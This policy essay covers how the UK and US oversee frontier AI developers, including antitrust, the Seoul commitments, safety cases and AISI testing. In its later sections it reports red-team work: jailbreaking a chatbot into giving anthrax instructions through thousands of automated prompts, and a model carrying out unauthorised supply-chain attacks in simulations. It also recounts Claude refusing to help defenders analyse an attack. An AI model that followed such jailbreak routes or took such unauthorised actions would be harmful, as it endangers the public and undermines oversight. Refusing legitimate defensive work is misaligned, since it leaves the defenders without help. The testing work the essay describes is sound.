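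A day earlier, technology leaders had signed a self-regulatory accord on AI at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). A developer could therefore make safety promises at the White House and still not know whether its conduct would satisfy a federal regulator.

Without an official benchmark, the regulator can still judge a company by its own claims. Ferguson said in August that the FTC's AI cases had focused on companies whose marketing promised more than their products delivered. This approach discourages false claims, but it gives the regulator little to enforce against a developer that makes few promises.

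Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June and has since asked the court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable. A judge who agreed would have to decide what counts as an adequate check, and that decision would bind only OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that governments have an important role in setting strong safety standards and that the policies should apply to the whole industry, Reporter.gr reported.

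A British court would have trouble deciding whether a frontier developer had been negligent. The judge asks whether the company took reasonable care, and part of the evidence is what other companies in the industry normally do. There are only a few frontier developers, and each sets its own thresholds, so there is little normal practice to consult. If AISI had published a particular test, the developer's lawyers could point out that the company ran it, or the claimant's lawyers could point out that it didn't.

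Customers could use the same benchmark. A hospital trust buying an AI agent may struggle to compare one company's "high" risk level with another's, but it could write a named test into the contract. If enough buyers did this, developers that didn't meet the requirement would lose sales, which would have the same effect as the fine in the two-company game, without any legislation.

All this suits a developer that expects to pass. One with weaker practices may prefer to go on arguing about what "reasonable" means.

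### One test in place of several

Microsoft and Meta told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that they wanted governments to take consistent approaches. This would save developers time. As a hypothetical example, if five countries each ran their own test and a team needed three weeks to prepare a model for each one, it would need fifteen weeks in total. If the governments accepted one another's results, it would need three.

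The companies' behaviour in the United States shows that they want this saving, but not above everything else. In a statement on American leadership in AI, Amodei wrote that Anthropic has long preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. But it supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, because it did not want to wait for Congress.

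OpenAI later made a similar choice. It used to oppose separate state rules, but in September 2026 it endorsed four Californian bills, including some it had previously lobbied against, according to NDTV. Both companies accepted the extra work of following a local standard when there would otherwise have been none.

A new UK test whose results no other government accepted would simply be a sixth for the team in the example.

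### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Testers can measure how often a model helps with a cyberattack, but those measurements can't settle how often is too often. A model might save millions of people time at work but slightly raise the chance that criminals will shut down a hospital's computers. The developer would collect the subscriptions, while much of the loss would fall on patients who may never have used the model and were never asked about the risk. The table for the two-company game doesn't include these patients.

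Amodei accepted in September that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and argued that slower development would leave more time for public debate. Altman had said in July that developers might have to slow down so that society could "harden" itself against new capabilities, according to ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026).

Some of the companies' sharpest critics agree that the companies should not define good practice themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" cannot write the rules for a technology this important, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, dismissed the White House accord and called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure",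 according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Because the companies and their critics agree on this point, the argument that a public authority should decide is hard to dismiss as lobbying.

Giving society a say is easier to accept in principle than in practice. Developers still make the final decision on most releases, and Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of AISI's pre-release testing in the same month that Amodei wrote about society having a say.

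An elected government also won't necessarily be more cautious than a company. President Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity "a HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. A developer that asks politicians to set the limit may get a looser one than its own. It could keep to its stricter limit, but less careful competitors would have official approval for their looser ones.

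### Agreements between competitors

If governments do not set limits, developers could try to agree on some among themselves, but competition law makes that risky. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by weighing their benefits to competition against their harm, according to Lawfare, an American legal publication.

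Cooperation on safety can fall almost anywhere on that scale. American authorities have previously said that companies may share cybersecurity information, The Indian Express reported. Work that requires access to a rival's unreleased models is less certain, according to Lawfare. An agreement to pause development is harder still, because competitors would jointly hold back the product they sell. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned that the law might prevent the kind of coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

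*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's request for regulators to issue guidance on which safety coordination is permissible. In September 2026, Amodei went further, writing that the American government need not take part in talks between developers but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

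OpenAI disagreed. Altman wrote that developers did not have to wait for an exemption or a law to start work. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. Antitrust experts told reporters that existing legal doctrines allow companies to coordinate to prevent catastrophic risks.

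On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that subscribers would get less for their money as a result (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs cite Amodei's 12 September essay, the supportive replies that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis posted the same day, and the line about competitive pressure in the employees' July statement.

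The plaintiffs object to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", not to a company that slows down by itself. These are allegations, and publicly agreeing with a rival's essay falls short of making a deal. Even so, the suit shows why a cautious company might want its instructions to come from a government, since developers that obey the same legal duty do not need to agree anything with one another.

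A voluntary list of practices gives developers weaker protection under competition law. Each developer could safely decide on its own to follow the list, but a joint promise to follow it might still lead to a lawsuit. British ministers could not remove the risk of an American lawsuit in any case, because an American court would apply American competition law. The UK also has its own ban on anti-competitive agreements, which the Competition and Markets Authority enforces.

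OpenAI and Anthropic have sought a form of cooperation that raises fewer of these problems. According to Fladgate, they have been negotiating a binding agreement to probe each other's models for weaknesses. It would cover only models already on sale, and it would not set a shared limit on how fast they develop new ones. Each company would also promise not to keep the other's data.

### The objection that the companies want to protect themselves

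Altman said in July that any slowdown must not "feel like regulatory capture for anyone". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains enough influence over its regulator to turn the rules to its advantage. Several critics think the developers' requests fit that description.

Their main argument is that the cost of compliance falls hardest on small companies. Suppose a new law costs every company £5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with sales of £10 billion and 25% for one with sales of £20 million. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have lawyers and security teams, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out, but a new competitor would have to hire them.

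Ferguson, who said he was giving a personal opinion, accused companies that lobby for regulation of seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The package's antitrust exemption made him even more suspicious. Fladgate reported his warning that this could look like "moat digging". "Moat" is investors' slang for whatever protects a company from competitors.

Gomez accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. He objects to who writes the guardrails and whose interests they serve, not to guardrails themselves. His company, Cohere, competes with these developers, so he has an interest of his own.

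Critics also suggest a financial motive. Anthropic has confidentially submitted a draft of the filing that American regulators require before a company can sell shares to the public, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. An official test could reassure investors, as a regulator's approval reassures a drug company's shareholders. But the timing shows only a possible motive, and investors might equally worry about a law that lets officials block the company's main product.

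A company might also hope to shift blame. If its model passes a government test and then causes harm, it can say that officials approved the model. Townhall's columnist claims that the companies want a liability shield at the taxpayer's expense. OpenAI's blueprint and Amodei's latest outline would keep developers liable, but a pass would still help a developer in court as evidence that it had taken care.

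The same columnist raises a problem that does not depend on anyone's motives. When Hugging Face tried to use Claude to analyse the attack on its systems, Claude refused, so the defenders used a Chinese model. If a government had defined good practice to include such refusals, defenders would have been worse off, because every developer that complied would also have refused to help them.

Amodei answers the charge of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic aims its proposals at companies like itself. He said it tries "very hard" to slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage, according to Fortune (2026). The record supports him on the cost to start-ups. SB 53 exempts companies with gross revenue below $500 million a year. Anthropic backed that exemption, and its own framework also has a size threshold. OpenAI's proposed national law would be similarly narrow,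 and the company says lawmakers should not use it to restrict models that anyone can download. A small company building ordinary AI products would have no compliance costs under any of these plans.

The reply is less convincing for a growing company. A challenger whose revenue passes $500 million would take on the full set of duties just as it began to threaten the market leaders, which would have paid for their compliance teams years earlier.

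There is also a conflict over which companies the duties should cover. OpenAI wants them to depend on a model's capabilities rather than its developer's size. Few companies would be covered now, but Ferguson notes that the cost of building a competitive model appears to be falling. For example, Quartz (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a downloadable model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in the summer of 2026, approached the performance of its American competitors at lower cost. As costs fall, a fixed capability threshold will cover smaller and smaller companies, whereas a revenue threshold would exempt them even if they had built something dangerous.

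A ban on downloadable models would help Amodei's company. When critics suspected him of wanting one, he acknowledged that it "would protect U.S. AI companies from competition" but denied that this was his goal and proposed other measures.

Exempting small companies does not resolve every objection. The Californian plaintiffs allege that the largest developers are restraining competition with one another, and a law that applied only to those developers could make that easier. Gomez would still object if the same companies wrote rules that Cohere might later have to follow.

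A rule that serves a company's interests can still be a good one. In the two-company game, a careful developer wants the fine because it removes a careless rival's advantage, and the fine also gives the public two tested models. The request is harder to defend if complying costs newcomers far more than the danger of their models would justify, or if the developers that ask for the rule also decide what counts as passing.

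## The principles and safety practices the government has written down

The UK government has already published several documents on what it expects of AI developers, from five broad principles to technical guidance on testing safeguards. An expectation is easiest to act on when it specifies an action, a threshold, a method of checking and a consequence. The table assesses each document on these four points.

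| Document | Names an act? | Sets a threshold? | Explains how anyone checks? | Attaches a consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five principles, March 2023 | No | No | Each regulator decides | Only where an older law already does |
| *Emerging processes*, October 2023 | Yes, many | No. Developers set their own | It suggests outside evaluators | No |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Yes | No. Developers set their own | Partly. Developers publish their frameworks | No |
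| AISI's guidance on safeguards and safety cases | Yes, steps for gathering evidence | No | Outsiders can examine the developer's argument | No |
| AI cyber security code, January 2025 | Yes | Minimum security measures, but no limit on a model's dangerous abilities | Assessors can use the matching European standard | No |

### Five principles for existing regulators

In its white paper of March 2023, the Conservative government asked regulators to apply five principles in their own fields:

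- safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and withstand attack
- appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI and how it reaches decisions
- fairness: systems should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's rights
- accountability and governance: an identifiable person or organisation should answer for each system
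- contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a decision that harms them

Ministers addressed the principles to regulators and did not make them legally binding. Many respondents to the consultation saw advantages in a legal duty on regulators. In its 2024 reply, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government chose to stay flexible and keep the question under review.

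A principle therefore affects a company only through existing law. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) updated its guidance on AI and data protection to cover fairness. An employer that sorts job applications with AI has reason to read that guidance, because data protection law already requires it to treat applicants' data fairly. The same law lets the ICO inspect employers and fine those that don't comply.

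To speed this up, ministers asked more than a dozen regulators, from Ofcom to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, to publish their plans for AI by the end of April 2024. They also offered £10 million for tools and skills, which is less than £1 million per regulator if split equally.

The government's reply uses a fictional case to show where the process fails. An accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys a recruitment tool from a British company that built it on a foreign developer's model. The model was trained on biased employment records, and the tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, Ms Smith, who claims discrimination. The accountancy firm would probably be liable under equality law, which rarely applies to companies earlier in the supply chain. The model's developer would probably escape liability, even if it was best able to find and correct the bias.

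In February 2024, the UK government said that developers of the most capable general-purpose models "currently face the least clear legal responsibilities". It made a case for binding requirements on them but would not legislate until it understood the risks better. The same month, the Financial Times reported that developers wanted more clarity about testing.

### Clearer expectations for banks than for developers

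A sector regulator can be much more specific with companies it already supervises. On 15 May 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury told financial firms how to prepare for attackers who use frontier AI. They said boards should understand the risks well enough to set strategy, and firms should fix software flaws faster, keep track of outside software on their networks and consider automated defences.

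In a footnote to their statement, the three authorities said they were not introducing new expectations. The statement still matters to banks because they must already follow the FCA's rules on operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep its services running during disruption). The law firm Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) called the statement a clear signal of how the regulator expects firms to apply those rules.

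In September, the FCA's review *Frontier AI cyber resilience* gave firms questions to work through, such as where repairs would get stuck if AI suddenly found many more flaws. In October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*, one firm's chatbot used a live list of warning signs to flag customers who might need a human adviser, while other firms had added oversight only after launching their systems.

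In November, the financial regulators proposed guidance on cyber resilience and opened a consultation that runs until 26 February 2027. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said firms "have asked us for clarity about what good cyber resilience looks like", according to LBC's *Financial regulators clarify cyber resilience expectations as threats grow*. Frontier developers have asked the government for similar clarity.

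These publications leave plenty to judgement. In its September questions, the FCA asks whether a firm can make urgent repairs "at an appropriate pace" but doesn't give a number of days. But a bank can discuss a doubtful case with its supervisor, which can take action if the bank handles it badly. The FCA also expects senior managers to be personally accountable for their firms' AI systems.

The company that trained the model has no such supervisor. Suppose a developer updates a model, and a bank chatbot that runs on it starts giving customers bad information about their mortgages. The FCA can ask the bank why it did not test the update or keep a fallback system, but the FCA has no comparable expectations for the developer's decision to release it.

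The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will cover significant AI failures and near misses at financial firms, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Frontier developers have no comparable duty to tell AISI when their agents escape from a test.

The FCA relies largely on persuasion with developers. It has called on AI providers to add clear disclaimers to financial information, and it plans to work with frontier developers on a framework for AI agents that handle payments and investments. Chatbots that give only general financial information fall outside its remit. Rathi told MPs in October that this remit might eventually have to change, but that the FCA was not yet asking for new powers over AI.

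Data protection is an important exception because it can reach the developer. William Malcolm, an ICO executive director, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026 that the ICO's remit covers personal data at every stage from training a model to running an app, according to the uncorrected transcript. A general principle can still be hard to apply. People have a right to ask an organisation to delete their data, but Malcolm acknowledged that a model cannot delete what it has learned, so the regulator must decide which filters or blocks would protect the right well enough. The ICO's powers also concern personal data, so it cannot use them to decide whether a model's ability to attack a power station is too dangerous.

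### Why ministers chose principles, and what regulators cannot do

Principles suit AI because its dangers depend on where people use it. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), told the same hearing that AI "is not one thing" and ranges from facial recognition to ChatGPT. She said the tax authority, HMRC, had tried to identify people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of those cases, she said, the claimants had not left permanently. The data did not show that some had returned across the Irish land border.

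Stephenson gave this as an example of a field that might need more regulation. It also supports having regulators who know their field, because testing the underlying AI would not have exposed a gap in the travel records.

Speed is another advantage. The FCA published its expectations without needing a new Act and added to them several times between May and November 2026. If attackers change their methods, it can revise its examples without waiting for Parliament.

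In her foreword to the 2024 reply, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote that the frontier developers Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had also supported the approach. That is a minister's summary, and the companies had little to lose by supporting principles that placed no direct requirements on them. Still, it weakens the argument that ministers imposed a vague system on an industry that had wanted precise rules from the start.

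At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, but their resources differ greatly. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the committee that it employed about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. Stephenson said the EHRC's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties.

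Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, compared AI with medicines, which a specialist regulator must approve before anyone can sell them. She asked whether any of the three regulators present could approve or refuse a new AI product in advance. Stephenson said that the EHRC could not. Malcolm said that organisations must consult the ICO about high-risk uses of personal data, but that the ICO has "no veto as such". Breeze did not answer directly, but he had already told the committee that Ofcom's powers over AI apply when companies deploy it for particular uses.

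Acting afterwards may be enough for a bank's chatbot, which the bank can switch off. It is much less useful when a developer publishes a model's files, because nobody can recall the copies others have downloaded.

### Nine areas of practice for frontier developers

On 27 October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley Park summit, officials published a document about the developers themselves. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) collected practices that some companies already followed and others that researchers were still discussing. It covers nine areas:

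1. responsible capability scaling, which means deciding in advance how precautions will increase as models become more capable
2. model evaluations and red teaming, in which testers measure a model's abilities and look for ways to misuse it
3. reporting on models and sharing information with governments, other developers and the public
4. security controls, especially for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
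5. a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
6. identifiers for AI-generated material, such as watermarks
7. research on the risks of AI
8. preventing and monitoring misuse
9. controls and audits of training data

Many leading companies had already committed to areas 2 to 7 in July 2023.

Responsible capability scaling links the other areas. A developer first assesses a planned model's risks before both training and release, because someone could steal a dangerous unreleased model. It then sets risk thresholds and commits to specific precautions for each. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer applies the precautions and assesses the remaining risk. If the precautions are not ready, it should be prepared to pause training or restrict access to the model. It should also tell the authorities, arrange outside checks and make named people responsible for key decisions.

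The government said a good threshold should be specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had reached it. "A significant increase in the risk of cyberattacks" would be too vague, because two experts could study the same results and disagree. A threshold that would be specific enough is "breaks into a specified test network without help in at least three of ten attempts". These numbers are hypothetical, since the government gave none.

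Officials also recommended a lower buffer threshold, so that a developer starts adding protections before a model becomes dangerous. In the same example, the developer might start when the model succeeds in one attempt out of ten. Without a buffer, one round of training could take the model from no successes to five in ten before anyone had prepared.

But the UK government doubted that tests could reliably detect every risk. It advised developers to consider other evidence, including experts' forecasts and surprising behaviour that formal tests weren't designed to detect. That advice is sensible, but it requires developers to use the judgement that the threshold was supposed to replace.

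Officials said outside evaluators should receive versions of the model without its safeguards, be able to fine-tune it (train it a little further) and, where possible, examine the filters around it. They also said evaluators should have "sufficient time", but did not specify how long. Three months later, developers were asking the government how long its tests would take.

The section on incidents asks developers to tell the authorities about security failures and about cases where an AI system caused substantial harm or came close to it. A report could include the dates, the models involved, the people affected and ways to prevent a repeat. Another of the companies' later requests was for a reporting duty, which OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon raised with MPs in October 2026. This passage could have served as a first draft, although it doesn't define "substantial".

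Officials called the document a "potential menu" and "not the final word on safety within frontier AI". They did not recommend any particular combination of practices, and they warned that some might prove unworkable or undesirable. These caveats were fair because the science was young, but they meant that a developer could adopt four areas and ignore the other five without contradicting anything the government had written.

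Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) follows the same nine headings as the government's document. The company sent its responses in a letter dated 5 October, three weeks before officials published that document. The government had asked frontier developers to publish their policies ahead of the summit so that readers could compare them. Common headings make it easier to notice if, for example, one company describes its protection of model weights in a page and another in a sentence. But the government set no minimum for the answers under each heading, so each company could decide how complete an answer to give.

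### The Seoul commitments on risk thresholds

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, the government got sixteen companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The full text, which the AGORA database reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered promises. Companies would assess risks before deploying a model, set risk thresholds, explain how they would stay below them and decide in advance what to do if a model crossed one. They would also keep improving their methods, assign responsibility inside the company, report publicly on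 their progress and explain how outsiders take part.

In this text, a threshold is the point at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The companies agreed to explain how they chose each threshold and to give examples. They also promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the threshold.

These promises are easier to check than the 2023 menu of safety practices because they specify the companies, the document and the deadline. In February 2025, anyone could see which companies had published a framework.

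By late 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also counted twelve. Four more companies had by then joined the original sixteen signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. Ten of the original sixteen had therefore kept this promise in a recognisable form.

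The content of a framework is harder to check. A company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether its precautions are adequate. It should take advice "as appropriate" from its home government, defined as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, that is the United States. Britain helped organise the commitments but gained no particular say over those companies' thresholds.

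A further clause lets companies change their approach as the science develops, provided that they explain the changes publicly. Fixed commitments would soon have become outdated. But the clause also allows a company to raise a threshold that its next model would otherwise cross, publish its reasons and still meet the commitments.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that the governments of 27 countries had also agreed, at the end of the summit, to develop shared risk thresholds. Two and a half years later, the UK still had no official thresholds.

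Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the commitments in the government's press release but said that governments would "obviously" need other regulatory measures too.

### AISI's guidance on safeguards and safety cases

The AI Security Institute's technical papers deal with how a developer can show that its precautions work. *Principles for safeguard evaluation* introduced a method for evaluating safeguards against misuse. The accompanying paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, sets out five principles as steps for a developer to follow. The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, then describes them and collects evidence that they are sufficient. It then plans how to reassess them after release, and finally explains why the evidence and the reassessment plan are good enough.

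The last step resembles a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Nuclear and aviation companies already use such arguments. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes three arguments that a developer could make about a dangerous task:

- inability: the model cannot do it
- control: existing safeguards prevent the model from doing it
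- trustworthiness: the model could do it but will consistently behave well

The template was meant to inform decisions about release. The paper presenting it calls it a proof of concept and acknowledges significant uncertainty about the details. As models become more capable, the inability argument becomes harder to make, and developers have to rely more on safeguards.

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case for safeguards against misuse. Invented numbers can show how such an argument works. Suppose a developer estimates that 200 people a year would try to plan a serious attack with its model, and that the model's help would raise each person's chance of success from 1% to 3%. Without safeguards, the developer should expect 200 × 0.02 = 4 additional attacks a year.

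The developer then pays testers to defeat the safeguards, which takes them 40 hours on average. The developer estimates that 95% of would-be attackers would give up before then, which leaves ten. The expected number of additional attacks falls to 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years.

An outsider can challenge each step of this argument, which makes it an improvement on a bare assurance that the safeguards are "robust". For example, the testers may have been less skilled than real criminals, or one successful attacker might post the method online and save everyone else the 40 hours. But the calculation cannot show whether one additional attack every five years is acceptable, and neither AISI nor ministers have published a figure to compare it with.

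### The code that became a European standard

The government has developed its written expectations furthest in cyber security. The National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines for building secure AI systems in November 2023, and three months later ministers planned to develop them into a code of practice.

The government published that voluntary code in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. For example, developers should train staff to recognise threats to AI systems, keep track of their models and data, and test security before release. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a standards body with members around the world, then based a technical specification and later a full European standard on the code.

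The standard partly addresses the concern about fragmentation that Microsoft and Meta raised in 2026, because a company that sells in several countries can follow one document. An assessor can also check compliance with the standard more easily than compliance with a principle such as "safety, security and robustness".

However, the standard covers only AI security, which the UK government defines as protecting AI systems from technical interference such as cyberattacks. A developer could follow the whole standard, protect its model from theft and still sell a model that is dangerously good at hacking other people's computers.

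The government has turned a voluntary security code into law before. It published a code for internet-connected household products in 2018, and ETSI based a European standard on it. Parliament then made some of the requirements compulsory, and since 2024 manufacturers of products such as smart speakers have had to meet them before selling those products in Britain. Companies had several years to learn the requirements before the law took effect.

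### The missing safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a dispute over the Seoul commitments. Google released the model as a preview on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. It published a six-page card about three weeks later and, according to TIME, a 17-page version on 28 April.

On 29 August, in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its word (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They complained that the report was late, that it contained little about outside testing and that Google would not confirm whether AISI had taken part.

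Google DeepMind replied to the letter that it was meeting its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. But the company told TIME that it had given AISI the model only after the March release. Both statements can be true, because Google did not say in its reply when AISI had checked the model.

The Seoul text does not clearly settle the argument. Companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model, to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to report publicly on what their models can do, but the reporting promise had no deadline. The parliamentarians could reasonably say that a report published weeks after millions of people could use a model comes too late to serve its purpose, while Google could reply that it had published one.

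The letter asked Google to fill these gaps by counting a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, publishing its safety reports on a fixed timetable, and naming its outside testers along with the dates of their tests. If the Seoul commitments had included those details, anyone could have settled the dispute by comparing dates.

A deadline tied to public release would still not cover dangers that arise during testing and internal use. A model card published on time can also lack detail. The pre-deployment promises were meant to make companies test early enough to change their plans, and a report only partly shows whether they did.

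Google had made a similar promise to the White House in July 2023, when it agreed to publish reports on major new models more powerful than existing ones, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025). Researchers criticised Meta's model card for Llama 4 as too brief. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying that it was "not a frontier model" and that OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. The Seoul commitments cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company can argue that a slightly weaker model falls outside them, even if many more people use it.

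For Google, the cost was bad publicity. No British regulator could fine it for a late model card.

### The AI Safety Index and the weakened promises

There is no official assessment of whether companies keep their commitments, so outside groups have published their own. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

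eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4), followed by OpenAI with a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind with a C (2.01). Meta rose to fourth place, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a C- for existential safety, which includes whether companies could keep control of far more capable systems.

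For the Seoul commitments, the most important finding in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Reviewers called this "moving goalposts".

A company can weaken a pledge without breaking the Seoul commitments, which allow it to change its approach if it explains why and do not require it to keep any particular threshold. The reviewers who said the frameworks had become weaker and the companies that said they had followed the agreed procedure could therefore both be right.

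The grades warrant some caution. The institute has long argued for strong action against catastrophic risks, and several of its reviewers share that view. A panel that worried more about bias or privacy might have ranked the companies differently. The reviewers relied mostly on public documents, so a company that works carefully but publishes little may score badly. A good grade also does not mean that any particular model is safe.

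Mistral objected that the method penalises models that anyone can download, because the businesses that use them can add controls to suit their own needs. That is a fair point about some safeguards, but it does not explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised in Seoul by the time METR made its list. Meta, which also offered downloadable models, had published one.

The institute sent all nine companies a survey to fill gaps in the public record. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that companies had shown little or no interest in earlier surveys. Five replied this time. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which had no legal duty to reply, did not.

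## What testing by the AI Security Institute tells a developer

Outside reviewers who grade published documents can judge only what a company chooses to write down. AISI can learn more because developers give it access to their models, and its staff try to make the models misbehave. But it does not say whether a model is safe enough to release.

### Following GPT-6 Astra through the process

Developers give the Institute access to their models under voluntary agreements. The one reached at Bletchley Park covered nine developers, including Amazon Web Services, Inflection AI and Mistral AI, and allowed for tests before and after deployment, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. Individual companies later made their own arrangements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements under which both institutes have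 worked with the company to attack its safeguards and fix the faults they found.

In August 2026, OpenAI's early tests of GPT-6 Astra gave such strong results that the company could not rule out "Critical", the cybersecurity level above "High" in its Preparedness Framework. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet tighter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model before deployment. The Cabinet Office confirmed that AISI had examined Astra before its public release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

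Developers can give AISI much more than they give their customers. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, including versions it did not sell, along with internal security information and data from its filters.

These special versions matter because when a public chatbot refuses to explain how to break into a network, a tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. AISI can test the model without safeguards to measure what it is able to do, and with safeguards to measure how much work an attacker needs to get past them.

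The AI Security Institute tests for more than hacking and weapons. Its publications include studies of whether models would sabotage safety research, whether they admit to being AI when asked, and how well they persuade people. Its staff also attack the monitoring systems that frontier developers use internally.

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times account in The Indian Express, describes a session in which four experts tried to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. It refused at first. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of equipment and a recipe. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said the team also got hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. He said the team shares such results with the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back.

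The developer chooses the fix, such as retraining the model, adding a filter, watching high-risk accounts more closely or limiting who can use the product. OpenAI did several of these for Astra. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model itself, although OpenAI also had other layers of protection.

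OpenAI then decided that this was good enough and released Astra to a limited set of organisations, saying that all paying ChatGPT users would get it over the coming days. On 28 September, AISI also reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than OpenAI's previous models had. By then the model was on sale, and the finding did not oblige OpenAI to change anything.

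### What AISI publishes and what it keeps private

In January 2026, an MP asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models AISI is testing, according to Parallel Parliament.

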